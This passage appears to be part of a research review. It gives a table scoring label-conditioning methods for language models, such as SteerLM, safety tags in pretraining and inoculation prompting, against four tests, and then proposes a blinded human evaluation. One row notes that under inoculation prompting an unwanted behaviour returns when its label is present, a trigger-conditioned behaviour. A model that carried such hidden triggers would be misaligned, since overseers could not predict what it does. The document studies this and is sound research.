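| SteerLM | Passed for toxicity, weaker for quality | Not tested; answers were long | Partly passed, on provocative prompts | Reversal raised toxicity slightly |
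| Hallucination tags | Passed, with human raters | Partly passed, at equal coverage | Not tested | Only an example of reversal |
| Faithfulness tokens in dialogue | Passed, with human raters | Not tested | Passed on automatic measures only | Not tested |
| Safety tags in pretraining | Passed, on harmful requests | Not tested | Passed, after training on maths | Unclear, because other data changed too |
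| Separate label channel | Passed, with a language model as judge | Not tested | Passed, on concepts not used for fitting | Opposing prompts only |
| Inoculation prompting | No scorer set the labels | Partly passed, with substitute tokens | Passed by default | Behaviour returned with the label |

No experiment passed all four tests. The most neglected one, matching surface features, would take little effort to run on a model like SteerLM. A researcher could generate many answers to each prompt with the quality label set to 3 and to 9, keep pairs of equal length, and ask people to check them for errors and missing information without seeing the labels. Repeating this with no label would show whether training had also improved the model's ordinary answers.
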